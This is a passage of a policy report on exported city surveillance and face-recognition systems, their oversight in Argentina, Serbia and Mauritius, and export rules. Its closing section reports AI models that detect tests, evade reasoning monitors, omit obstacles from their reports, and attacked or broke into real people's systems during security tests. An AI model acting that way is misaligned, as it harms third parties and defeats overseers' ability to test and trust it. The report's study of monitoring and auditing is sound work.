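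In September 2022 Liberatori ruled that the city had implemented the system unconstitutionally. She set four conditions for restarting it:

- The legislative committee must exist, and the Public Defender must be able to do its oversight work.
- The city must create the register.
- The city must carry out an impact assessment, which it had never done.
- The city must consult the public.

On 28 April 2023 the appeal court rejected the challenges by the city and the public prosecutor's office. The court required working oversight bodies, public information about the system, and an investigation into whether the system affected some groups more than others.

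Liberatori did not strike down the law that authorised the system, although an amparo would have allowed her to review it. She also did not forbid the city to use CONARC, the warrant database whose errors had led to wrongful stops. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the system could therefore return legally. The ruling fell far short of the ban on face recognition that some campaigners want. But a ruling about missing committees and registers is hard to dispute on appeal, because the city could have answered it by producing them and was unable to.

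### Who should audit it?

In February 2024 the court kept the system off because the parties couldn't agree on an audit, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*. The court told the city and three civil-society groups, ODIA, Vía Libre and CELS, to work out an institutional framework, a budget and a method.

One proposal was a black-box audit, which tests what a system does without looking inside it. ODIA's president, Tomás Pomar, accepted that this is standard in the market but thought it wasn't enough for such an important state system. A black-box audit could measure how often the software mistakes one person for another, but it could not have found the Interpol entries, the anonymous accounts or the signs of deleted records, which were found by reading the databases.

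The ministry also proposed switching the system on and auditing it while it ran. The groups objected that the ruling prohibited its use until the controls existed. An auditor can't fully measure performance at a busy station without running the software there, but a limited test could get around this problem. The auditor could load only volunteers' faces, send no alerts to officers and delete everyone else's templates at once. The parties would still have to agree on who the auditor is, which Beatriz Busaniche, the president of Vía Libre, called part of "the big problem".

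Amnesty International found that in 2026 the legislature still had not set up the committee and the Public Defender's office had never filed the reports it owed (JURIST, *Amnesty International decries Argentina’s expanding AI surveillance as tool of social control*). Before the ruling, the city could run the system without a committee and face no consequences. Since then, the missing committee has been one of the reasons the system stays off. A government that wants to use the system again now has a motive to create the committee, although the committee may be weak.

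### What gave the checks force

The two cases differ mainly in when the checks were enforced. This matters because a check before launch can prevent harm that would already have happened by the time a court ruled. In Serbia the ministry needed a legal basis and an acceptable assessment before it could start, and failed to get either. In Buenos Aires nobody enforced the equivalent duties until officers had stopped or arrested at least 140 people because of database errors.

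But a formal refusal doesn't show whether the operator obeys it. Gallardo could send police to take the data, whereas the Serbian commissioner's inspectors took statements and looked at documents. As a result, the public record details how Buenos Aires misused its system, but there is only indirect evidence of whether Serbia has used one. Serbia would have benefited from an inspection like Gallardo's, and Buenos Aires from an assessment like the ones Marinović rejected.

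Political rivalry helped oversight in Argentina. The airport police and the civil registry answered to a national government that was hostile to the city's, so they had no reason to protect it. This help can disappear after an election and can make honest findings look partisan. Serbia had no comparable rival, since the same coalition controlled the government and the interior ministry. The EU partly filled that role from outside, but it could only hold up Serbia's progress towards membership and couldn't inspect police servers.

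Publicity mattered most in Serbia, where SHARE had no court order. Its volunteers photographed and mapped the cameras, and by March 2021 they had found 1,055 at 473 locations, while the ministry's website listed 243. More than 16,800 people had signed a petition against biometric surveillance. This method works much better against installation than against a hidden change in use, because anyone can count cameras from the street but can't see their software.

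### What got past them

Serbia's existing cameras stayed up after the government dropped the draft laws. Authorities continued to install more, and 42 local governments bought surveillance cameras, some with face recognition, according to Biometric Update. BIRN's reporters found more than 30 purchases of such equipment by public institutions, which now include hospitals, prisons and utility companies as well as schools. They sent 32 requests for information, and ten institutions ignored them, Vreme reports. Privacy International's *Serbia’s Expanding Surveillance Network Raises Privacy and Legal Concerns* puts the total at thousands of devices over five years, including number-plate readers, drones and voice-recognition tools.

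The campaign had focused on one ministry and one supplier. A school can install a dozen cameras with built-in recognition without a national police law, and a commissioner's office can't inspect every school. Some buyers may never use the recognition. A central register of purchases, like the one the Buenos Aires law requires for video surveillance, would at least show the commissioner where to look.

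Argentina had a similar problem. The court's order covers only the capital's system. Al Sur counted more active face-recognition initiatives in the country in 2025 than in 2021, and because the capital's system was off throughout, the growth must have come from elsewhere. In July 2024 Patricia Bullrich, then the federal security minister, created an AI unit by ministerial resolution, without a vote in Congress. The resolution allows the unit to use face recognition on live camera footage, sets no limits on how long the unit can keep data, and provides for no independent oversight.

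In October 2025 the federal government also bought a licence from Clearview AI, a US company that has collected more than 70 billion face images from the internet. Data-protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined the company for how it collects the images. The security ministry says that the federal police use face recognition only in active judicial investigations, and Amnesty found no evidence that the police had used Clearview to identify protesters.

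The licence for the search tool cost $33,500. A police force can quietly buy such a tool and use it on photographs it already has, whereas a city can't install a network of cameras unnoticed. The conditions in the Buenos Aires rulings apply to a particular system with cameras, a watchlist and a register, so they don't cover a tool like this. A law that applied to any police search for a face, whatever the equipment, would cover both.

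### Mauritius after the 2024 election

An election can also lead to a check on surveillance. In November 2024 voters removed the government of Pravind Jugnauth, who had assured parliament that the safe-city data was under control. In 2025 the new government disclosed and halted a phone-interception system. It also alleged that someone had destroyed evidence. Because this allegation implicates the new government's political opponents, a court or forensic examiner needs to test it.

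The police refused to show the state's auditors the camera leases, even though the constitution supported their request. An incoming government can open files that its predecessor closed and has an obvious motive to do so. But a change of government comes too late if officials can delete records before they leave, which is a good reason to keep copies of the logs outside their control from the start.

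Halting the interception system did not affect the cameras, which were separate. The new government has kept the safe-city system and, in July 2026, was considering adding artificial intelligence to it.

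## What do exporting countries require of sellers?

Nearly all the checks described so far came from the countries that bought the systems. The seller's government has a different kind of power, because the supplier's head office, engineers and bank accounts are within its reach. A Chinese court, for example, could question an engineer in Shenzhen far more easily than a Kenyan court could.

### The EU's export licence

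The EU relies mainly on Regulation 2021/821, which controls exports of dual-use items (goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses). Exporters always need a licence for items on the regulation's control list, such as equipment that intercepts phone calls. Face recognition isn't among the surveillance items on that list. Article 5 extends control to unlisted "cyber-surveillance items" that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights.

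Article 5 can take effect in two ways, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict. A national licensing authority can tell an exporter that a particular sale needs a licence. Or, if an exporter's own checks show that the buyer intends such a use, the exporter must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

The two routes have different thresholds. The authority can act if the items "are or may be intended" for repression, but the exporter must report only if it is aware that they are intended for it. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) define awareness as positive knowledge, so the possibility of misuse isn't enough. The guidelines also expect exporters to investigate, so they can't just avoid finding out. But an exporter that investigates and finds only a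 serious risk has no duty to report it, unless its own country has set a lower threshold, as the regulation allows. The authority may therefore never hear of a sale it could have acted on.

To fall under Article 5, an item must be "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" using data from information and telecommunication systems. For a safe-city system, the answer differs from part to part:

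- Cameras that film people in public places are outside the definition, even if they have high resolution.
- Face-recognition software that can analyse stored video may be inside it, if the developer designed it mainly for covert surveillance.
- The whole system, with cameras and AI working together, could also be inside it.

Under the guidelines, surveillance in a public place can count as covert if somebody uses the data for purposes that people don't know about. The feed to Ecuador's intelligence agency fits this description closely, although a supplier can argue that its software exists to find fugitives and that the cameras are in plain view. The operator may make the surveillance covert after the supplier has delivered the equipment, so an official who classifies the item before export has to guess what the operator will do.

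*EU Commission publishes new guidelines on scope of catch all controls*, by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, notes that the guidelines don't legally bind exporters, although the regulation does. Both concern exports from the EU, so they matter for the French companies that Al Sur found in Latin America but not for equipment that Huawei ships from China.

### Do the AI Act's bans reach exports?

The EU's AI Act bans several biometric practices, including live face recognition by police in public places. That ban has exceptions for certain searches, such as those for missing people or suspects in specified crimes. The Act's bans generally don't apply when a European company sells a system to a police force outside the EU for use there.

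The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that the Act's bans cover placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service in the EU, or using it, but that the ban on live face recognition covers only use. It therefore doesn't stop a company from selling the software, even to a European police force, though the police break the law if they use it in a prohibited way.

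The Act does have some reach abroad. It applies to foreign companies if the output of their system is used in the EU, and to any deployer established in the EU. A deployer is a body that uses a system under its own authority. If a European contractor runs cameras for a foreign police force, the deployer would normally be the police, not the contractor, because under the Commission's guidelines a body that brings in contractors under its control is still the deployer.

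In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to extend the Act to companies in the EU that sell banned systems outside it. In the amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Parliament justified the extension as necessary for the EU to be true to its values. During the negotiations, Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* accused legislators of a double standard for being willing to allow these exports. The final Act did not include the extension.

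The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, did not close the gap. *Article 2*, on the Act's scope, still covers providers that place AI systems on the market "in the Union". The Omnibus added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil-society groups, cites these bans as evidence that legislators recognise some harms and overlook others, including those from exports.

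Parliament's clause would have been hard to apply to face recognition. Since European police may use it live in exceptional cases, the software itself isn't illegal, and an official can't tell from inspecting it how the buyer will use it. The clause would have worked better against software with almost no lawful use, such as a program that infers people's religion from their faces.

### What a US listing stops

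In October 2019 the US government added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may send them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), covers 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies, including Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. The stated reason was their part in repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this appeared to be the first use of the list against companies accused of human-rights violations that didn't otherwise involve US-controlled items. In 2020 the government also listed CloudWalk, the company that was to receive face images from Zimbabwe.

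Anyone who wants to send a listed company an item covered by US export rules needs a licence, even to re-export it from another country. The bureau refuses these licences by default, with a few exceptions such as items that protect against chemical or biological agents. A listed company may therefore lose access to American chips and software, or have to find replacements.

But the listing doesn't prohibit the company from selling its own products or foreign police forces from buying them, and it doesn't require the company to change how it treats customers. In 2026, seven years after the listing, Semafor still described Hikvision cameras as part of the typical Chinese-financed package in Africa. Huawei, which the US listed earlier in 2019 on other grounds, also kept supplying safe-city systems. The listings may have made these companies' products worse or more expensive, but they didn't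 remove them from the market.

### The American export programme

The US government now also promotes exports of American AI. In a July 2025 order, the president told the Commerce Department to help companies sell complete American AI packages abroad. That October, the department's International Trade Administration (2025) asked for public comments on the programme. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reports that the department has chosen 33 consortia, led by 19 companies, for what it now calls the American SI ("super intelligence") Exports Program.

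Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), officials may introduce the consortia to foreign governments, refer them to sources of federal finance and give their export-licence applications priority. The examples of eligible applications include defence and government administration, so a police system could qualify, although the programme isn't specifically for surveillance.

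The department considers four things when it selects a consortium: compliance with the programme's requirements, support for the policy goals of the president's order, national security, and cybersecurity. None of the four mentions human rights. Applicants have to describe their privacy measures, but they do so as part of securing the software. Officials look at end users and end uses as a matter of national security.

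These consortia also don't have to name a buyer, so the department can approve a package without knowing which police force, if any, will operate it. They generally don't have to identify local implementation partners either, though no partner may be controlled by a "country of concern". In Buenos Aires and Mauritius, the local integrator was the company that outsiders most needed to question.

The department planned to open a second route on 30 November 2026, for groups formed around particular foreign deals. These deals have a known buyer, so officials could ask about the buyer's laws, watchlists and courts. *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. The government could also use the programme to advance human rights,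 for example by promoting a police system only if it has an audit log that outsiders can inspect.

### China's rules for companies and for faces

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military, nuclear and dual-use items. Officials deciding on a licence must consider factors including national security, China's international obligations, the destination, the end user and the end use, but the law doesn't list human rights in the destination country as a factor. Ordinary cameras and face-recognition software don't appear to need a licence under the law, and there is no public sign that it has stopped a safe-city sale.

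When an item needs an export licence, Chinese law requires the end user to promise not to change its use or pass it on without permission. An exporter that discovers a possible change must report it at once. These rules would be useful for surveillance systems because they already give the Chinese authorities a way to learn about mission creep, but the authorities use them to protect China's security interests.

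China also regulates face recognition at home. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security issued measures, effective 1 June, that require organisations to carry out an impact assessment before they use the technology. Organisations may install recognition equipment in public places only where public security requires it, and must put up clear signs. These rules are more specific than anything the Mauritian government announced for its own system.

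The measures apply to face recognition carried out in China, so they don't bind the Mauritian police or Huawei's engineers in Port Louis. If the test copy of Lahore's system that Huawei admitted to having in China held real faces, the measures might cover it, though Huawei could argue that testing falls under their exemption for research and the training of algorithms. China's general data-protection law, which applies to personal data processed in China whatever the person's nationality, would be a stronger basis for a complaint.

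### What the trade data show

The best-known statistical study of this trade, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, covers 1,636 deals involving 136 importing countries. Wired reported that Chinese firms had 201 export deals for face recognition and US firms had 128.

The economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China. They did not show the same tendency with AI from the US or with other advanced technologies from China, so China's general trade links with them don't explain the pattern. These governments were also especially likely to buy in years of domestic unrest.

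The study found that the purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions. This doesn't establish that the technology caused the decline, since a government that is becoming more repressive may both buy cameras and weaken its courts. Like CSIS's count of Huawei agreements, the data are also limited because the deals differ greatly in size.

The same economists have stronger evidence on cause and effect from within China. *AI-tocracy* (2023) matched government contracts for face recognition with records of protests and found that local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest. To test whether the technology reduced protests, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people protest but not how much technology the police have. Weather that usually favours protests led to fewer of them in places that had bought more of the technology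 than in places that had bought less. The companies with government contracts also went on to develop more products and were more likely to export.

This result may not carry over to Kampala or Belgrade, because Chinese police combine cameras with many other controls. But it suggests why foreign restrictions have a limited effect on the suppliers, since government contracts in China support their research whether or not American firms will sell to them.

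### Would buyers go elsewhere?

A common objection to export controls is that a buyer refused by one seller will find another. Buyers have many sellers to choose from. Uganda bought its cameras from China and its vehicle trackers from Russia. The recognition programs that Serbia's interior ministry reportedly installed came from Russia and Japan.

Suppose a refused buyer finds another seller with probability q, and the replacement does s times as much harm as the refused system would have. The expected harm after refusal is then qs times the original. If q = 0.9 and the replacement is equally harmful, refusal prevents only a tenth of the expected harm. At the same q, refusal increases expected harm if the replacement does over about 11 percent more harm, for example because its supplier provides no audit log.

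Attaching conditions to a sale can reduce harm more than refusing to sell. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a seller insists on logs and outside inspection, which halve the harm. If 70 percent of buyers accept and the rest buy an equally harmful system elsewhere, the remaining harm is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3, or 65 percent of the original. The benefit shrinks as more buyers refuse, and a government that wants to track its opponents will probably refuse. Conditions therefore work best where the danger is carelessness, as with the warrant database in Buenos Aires. Exporting governments could reduce the number of buyers that go elsewhere by agreeing on the same conditions.

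Refusing a sale can still be right when the harm is likely and severe. A company that knows a police force will use its software to hunt dissidents is responsible for helping, even if a competitor would have done the same.

Another objection is that export controls treat buyers as passive recipients of foreign technology. Gagliardone's research supports this, as does the finding that governments buy in years of unrest. But suppliers also create demand, as Huawei's reported unsolicited bid in Mauritius suggests. In addition, a foreign rule that annoys the government buying a system may help the people under surveillance.

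A foreign licensing official may also judge badly. A rule based on a country's reputation could deny a useful emergency call centre to a democracy with a weak data-protection law. Exporting countries could avoid much of this problem by requiring disclosure. If they had made every exporter list the algorithm's maker, its version and the local integrator on a public register, Judge Gallardo could have looked up what the city of Buenos Aires refused to tell him. Disclosure would leave the decision to the buyer and help courts, auditors and journalists in the buyer's country.

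### After delivery

Even a careful check at the time of sale would have missed much of the harm described here. An EU exporter would have found no plan for repression in Buenos Aires, where the law restricted the system to fugitives. In Mauritius, the police needed only to upload pictures to start using face recognition. Uganda is a harder case, because opposition leaders warned when the cameras were installed that the police would use them against demonstrators. An exporter bound by Article 5 would have had to look into those warnings, but the warnings alone would not have counted as positive knowledge.

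The rules differ in what they require once a system is running.

| Rule | Does it cover an exported safe-city system? | Duties after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| EU dual-use Regulation, Article 5 | Possibly the recognition software, not the cameras | None specific to running systems; guidelines advise exporters to stop contributing to harm |
| EU AI Act bans | No, if buyer and use are outside the EU | None for such a system |
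| US Entity List | No, it restricts supplies to listed companies | None towards the buyer's public |
| US export programme | Yes, if it is part of a selected package | None among the selection criteria |
| China's Export Control Law | Only if the item is controlled | Report a possible change of user or use |
| China's face-recognition measures | No, they apply in China | None abroad |

None of these rules appears to require the exporter of an ordinary safe-city system to monitor how the police use it, report abuse or withdraw support. The EU's rule comes closest. The Council of the European Union's guidelines advise exporters to review the buyer's intentions before and during a transaction, and to draw up a plan to correct any harm they contribute to. A twenty-year maintenance contract could reasonably count as a continuing transaction, but the guidelines don't settle this.

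Software updates could give the EU rule more force, because the regulation treats sending software abroad electronically as an export. If the recognition software falls under Article 5, the exporter has to apply the awareness test again before it sends a new version. By then it may have positive knowledge, for example because its engineers have seen the watchlist or a court has ruled against the police. Licensing authorities can also revoke a licence, but that stops only later deliveries and leaves installed equipment running.

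Requiring suppliers to withdraw support would create risks. If a supplier stops sending security updates, the cameras keep working but become easier for outsiders to break into. If the supplier can switch the system off remotely, it gains power over another country's police, and perhaps its government does too. An exporting country could reduce these risks by requiring suppliers to keep repairing security holes and to suspend the recognition function only when a court or regulator in the buyer's country has ruled its use unlawful. This wouldn't help people in countries without independent courts, where the exporting government would have to decide for itself whether to allow the sale.

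## Which lessons carry over to more capable AI?

The software in most safe-city systems only checks whether two faces or two number plates are alike enough to raise an alert. Companies now sell AI that can describe a whole scene, search video for anything a user types and carry out tasks. Lessons from the older systems apply to the newer ones only where the cause of a problem would remain if the software changed.

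Guillermo Ibarrola's arrest in Buenos Aires shows how to apply this test. A more accurate matcher would have led to the same arrest, because the error was in the warrant. A more capable model might have prevented the arrest by detecting from the full file that the robber was an older man, but only if someone had given it that task.

The lesson about secrecy carries over to more capable AI. The Mauritian police refused to show state auditors their leases, and they could refuse just as well if the leases covered a language model. It also remains true that when software looks for something rare, even a low error rate can make most of its alerts false. Advice about thresholds and watchlist length is less useful, because some of the new systems have no threshold or watchlist.

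The problem of late regulation probably carries over too. Kenya passed its data-protection law five years after Nairobi got its cameras. Domino Theory notes that reports since then show no significant change in what the system covers or can do, though this is weak evidence because outsiders can't see inside the system. The monitoring group Freedom House found that the law leaves the government ample discretion over data related to national security. Huawei, the system's supplier, also contributed to Kenya's 2022 digital master plan, under which the country will build more intelligence capabilities into its surveillance, and the government announced its AI plan at a conference that Huawei hosted.

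### What newer products add

In 2025, the Chinese camera makers Hikvision and Dahua brought plain-language search to ordinary video recorders with functions called AcuSeek and WizSeek. A user types a description, such as "man with a red backpack", and the software finds matching moments in the stored video.

Software of this type usually converts both the typed words and each picture into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. It scores every picture by how closely its list matches the list for the words, and shows the user the highest-scoring ones. If the software has no minimum score, a detective who searches for a man with a red backpack and asks for 20 results gets 20 people, even if the man never passed a camera.

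Such a search also needs no watchlist or face template, so a law that restricts biometric data may not cover it. Serbia generally forbids the police to process biometric data from cameras in public places, but a search for "person holding a banner" does not identify anyone by their physical features. An officer who gets a clear picture from that search can then identify the person in other ways.

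Some AI models write descriptions of what a camera shows, and these take up far less storage than video. Suppose a model writes 100 characters about each camera every ten seconds. For a network of 4,000 cameras, the number Huawei announced for Mauritius, a year of descriptions would take up about 1.3 terabytes, while a single day of video at four megabits per second would take up about 173 terabytes. A police force could obey a rule to delete footage after 31 days and still keep searchable descriptions of it for decades.

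The next step is an agent, a model that chooses its own actions and carries them out through other software, such as searching video or sending a patrol. There seems to be no public record of an exported safe-city system that dispatches police this way. But buyers are moving towards more automation, as the plans in Hong Kong and Mauritius show.

Islamabad's command centre had too few staff to watch more than a fraction of the camera footage. That limit worked as a safeguard, though nobody designed it as one. All these tools remove it, because software can describe the picture from every camera.

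### How often models misread a picture

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers, who work at Google, wanted to measure how often a model is right every time, because ordinary tests usually report only how often it is right on one try.

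A model's single-try score and its consistency score can differ widely. If c of its six answers are right, the chance that four picked at random from the six are all right is C(c,4) / C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from n. With five right answers out of six, the model scores 83 percent on a single try but only 5/15, or 33 percent, on consistency.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to get four answers right on each of the four variants, they averaged 85.8 percent. The models' ranking stayed similar, but the gaps grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on consistency. A police force that compared only single-try scores could therefore badly underestimate the difference between two products.

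An AI model sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed about 73 percent to errors of visual perception. A second model arrived at nearly the same share. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31 percent of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects made up 23 percent. Partly hidden objects were another recurring problem, and all of these errors matter on a crowded street.

When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 points on vision. A buyer therefore probably can't fix a model's visual weaknesses by paying for more reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions that includes tracking objects, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy.

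These results don't give an error rate for street cameras. The Google researchers kept only questions that some model had answered wrong and at least three of four people had answered correctly, which favors people in the comparison. Even so, a single person working without aids got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, below the best models' scores on a single try. A good model may describe an ordinary street more accurately than a tired officer does.

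Even rare errors add up when a model produces millions of descriptions. A model that describes the footage from each of 4,000 cameras every ten seconds produces about 34.6 million descriptions a day. If it wrongly reports a gun once in a million descriptions, the command centre gets about 35 false reports every day. If real guns are rare on the city's streets, most gun reports will be wrong, just as most face alerts can be.

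Using a second model to check the first is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they came from three competing companies and had little trouble with the other three variants. A picture that misleads one model may well mislead the model that checks it. Officers in Buenos Aires had a similar problem when they checked alerts against the record that had caused the error.

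The results also affect the acceptance test. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its close variants, and most groups of variants with a failure had just one. Passing a staged scene at noon is therefore weak evidence that the system would pass the same scene with a parked van in the way. A buyer would have to repeat each scene several times and vary it, and would still have tested only the kinds of scene that somebody had thought of.

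### When the software can detect a test

A face matcher gives two pictures the same score whether an inspector or a police officer submits them, as long as nobody changes the software, so an inspector can test it with volunteers who walk past the cameras. A general model, however, may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing that it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both new models were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. An AI agent working for the police might, for example, fail to mention that a broken camera left half the street out of its search.

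Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that earlier models did little better than chance at telling the researchers' tests from real use. The work, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, shows that a careful tester can make a test hard to recognise. But the result is from April and concerns particular models, and a police inspector who stages a robbery in front of a camera will usually be less convincing than a specialist institute.

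OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it together with the findings on evaluation awareness. If a face matcher scans 30,000 passers-by without a false alert, that is good evidence about the next 30,000 at the same camera. A similar record is weaker evidence for an agent, which faces a much wider range of situations and can choose among many actions in each.

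Asking a model what it would do is no substitute for observing what it does. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the US company Anthropic. During one of AISI's security tests, the model had tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people outside the test. In replays, it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

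One remedy is to compare the agent's error rate on announced tests with its error rate on real work. An inspector could draw 1,000 past cases at random from the agent's log and have people check them against the video. Because the inspector picks the cases after the work is done, the agent can't know which ones will be checked. If the agent made errors in 10 of 1,000 test cases and 30 of the 1,000 real ones, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Real work may be harder, though, so the inspector would have to compare cases of similar difficulty.

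### Where the model runs

This remedy requires the log, and who has it depends on where the model runs. Many capable models run on their maker's computers, and customers send them requests over the internet. Other makers license copies for buyers to install, or publish the model for anyone to download.

| Arrangement | Who sees the requests | Who can withdraw the model | What an outside overseer can do |
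|---|---|---|---|
| The maker hosts it | The maker and usually the customer | The maker, at once | Demand records from the maker or order it to stop, if the maker is within reach |
| The operator installs a licensed copy | The operator, and the maker only if the operator lets it | The operator; the maker can usually only stop updates | Inspect the operator's computers |
| The maker releases it openly | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, for copies already downloaded | Inspect the operator's computers and test an identical copy without anyone's permission |

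When an AI company hosts its own model, it can monitor every police request and refuse any of them. No safe-city system in the earlier cases had such a check from outside the police. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes monitoring and blocking safeguards of this kind. If the company finds that a police force is using its model to track a politician, it can close the account the same day.

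Records also let investigators study past incidents. After the Mythos 5 incident in July 2026, AISI (2026) could reconstruct what the model had done, replay the scenario and examine the reasoning behind the attack.

A developer can search its own records for past incidents, but the search may miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests that should have had no internet access. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, from January. The company came across the set in August while collecting material to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review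 the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incident as severe.

No safe-city operator in the earlier cases has shown that it could search its own past records like this. But the first search was incomplete, and the gap was found because the company was preparing records for outsiders. The reviewer was a model from the same family as the models it reviewed, so it might share their blind spots. The search covered the company's test and training records, and searching customers' requests would raise privacy questions.

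The maker also isn't an independent overseer, because it sells the service and has a reason to keep a large customer. Its home government may press it to share what it sees or to cut off a foreign police force. When the buyer uses a hosted model, descriptions of its streets leave the country. Critics of Chinese systems in Kenya warn about this dependence on foreign cloud centres, and it would be the same if the centre were in Virginia.

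If a local company builds the police product on top of a hosted model, the model's maker may see only that company's account, not the individual users behind it. Argentina's civil registry had this problem when it could trace millions of lookups in its log to a ministry but not to a person.

Once a police force installs its own copy of an openly released model, the situation becomes much like Lahore's or Belgrade's. Outsiders learn only what the operator chooses to reveal, unless a court orders an inspection. The model has one advantage over the secret algorithm in Buenos Aires, because any researcher can measure its errors without asking the city or the maker. But the operator can remove any safeguards the maker built in, and the maker cannot recall the copy.

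### An exported agent, step by step

Suppose a police force in an EU country buys an agent from a foreign supplier. A camera films a man running with a long umbrella, and a model describes the umbrella as a rifle. The agent finds him on other cameras, writes an incident report and sends two patrols, whose officers stop him at gunpoint. If each of the three steps (watching, writing, sending) went right 97 times in 100, and errors in one step didn't affect the others, the whole chain would go right about 91 times in 100. In practice errors do affect later steps, because each step relies on the ones before it.

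At the watching step, the supplier makes claims about how well the model describes scenes. The force can check these claims by staging scenes in front of its own cameras, including some with umbrellas. If a description is wrong, the supplier can blame the model's maker, the maker can blame the camera's angle, and the force can blame both companies, unless the contract makes one company responsible for the whole product. The log has to hold the original pictures as well as the description, because the description is what is in dispute. An officer can also give the system a new use by typing one sentence. Adding "also report groups of more than ten people" turns a weapons detector into a protest monitor without anyone buying or installing anything, so somebody outside the team that writes these instructions has to approve changes to them. This step is easy to switch off because the cameras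 can go on recording without it.

In the writing step, the agent produces the report that everyone later relies on. It may turn "possibly a rifle" into "a rifle", and anyone who checks only the report will find it consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 40 percent of failures were near misses, off by one or with a single wrong element, and a reader can easily overlook one wrong detail in an otherwise accurate report. The officer who signs the report should therefore watch the video first, and the force has to allow time for this because that officer will probably be blamed for any error. The log should keep the agent's draft, the officer's changes and a list of what the agent couldn't check. The reports can also be put to a new use without much notice, for instance when another agency starts to receive them. If someone switches this step off, officers can write the reports themselves as long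 as they keep practising.

Sending a patrol is the step that can hurt somebody before anyone corrects the error, so a dispatcher should first confirm the alert from the pictures. Whether that is realistic depends on the number of alerts. Checking 35 false gun reports a day takes about 35 minutes at a minute each. If the model makes ten times as many errors, checking takes nearly six hours, and the dispatcher will start to approve alerts without looking. The chief who allowed the agent to send patrols should answer for that choice, even if the software error came from the supplier.

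The logs of the third step are the hardest to assemble. With a hosted model, the model's maker may hold the agent's requests, while the police hold the patrol's radio messages and the video. An investigator needs one incident number that links all three. At least one record should come from equipment that the agent can't influence. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team discovered the July incident after noticing unusual data transfers leaving its research systems.

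A police board or regulator could require its approval before the agent dispatches patrols for a new purpose, such as noise complaints or a politician's motorcade. Emergency call systems and cameras often come in one package, so the force also needs to plan how to shut off the agent while people keep answering calls. An annual drill in which staff dispatch patrols without the agent would show whether they still can.

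### What the EU's AI Act would require

The EU's AI Act answers most of these questions. It would apply to this agent because the police use it inside the EU. It places duties on suppliers and users of "high-risk" systems, which include software that identifies people by their faces from a distance and software that dispatches police.

| Question | Main duty in the Act | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
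| Who verifies the claims? | The supplier assesses the system before sale; two competent people confirm a face match before anyone acts on it | Suppliers of dispatch software assess themselves; national law can exempt police from the two-person rule |
| Who answers for an error? | The police monitor the system and report serious incidents; the supplier passes them to the authority, normally within 15 days | The Act sets no compensation for the person harmed |
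| Who holds the logs? | The system records events automatically; supplier and police each keep the logs they control for at least six months | No single body has to hold the whole record |
| Who approves a new use? | A public body assesses the effect on fundamental rights before first use and updates the assessment when things change | The police write the assessment themselves |
| Who can switch it off? | A person must be able to stop the system; authorities can order its withdrawal | An authority has to learn of the problem first |

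The Act's logging rules for face recognition are more exact than anything in the Buenos Aires system. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the software searched, which pictures produced a match and who verified the result. But the Act requires logs to be kept for a minimum of only six months, and in Buenos Aires two years passed between the end of regular use and the seizure of the data. A city that kept logs only for the minimum period could have lawfully deleted nearly all of them by then.

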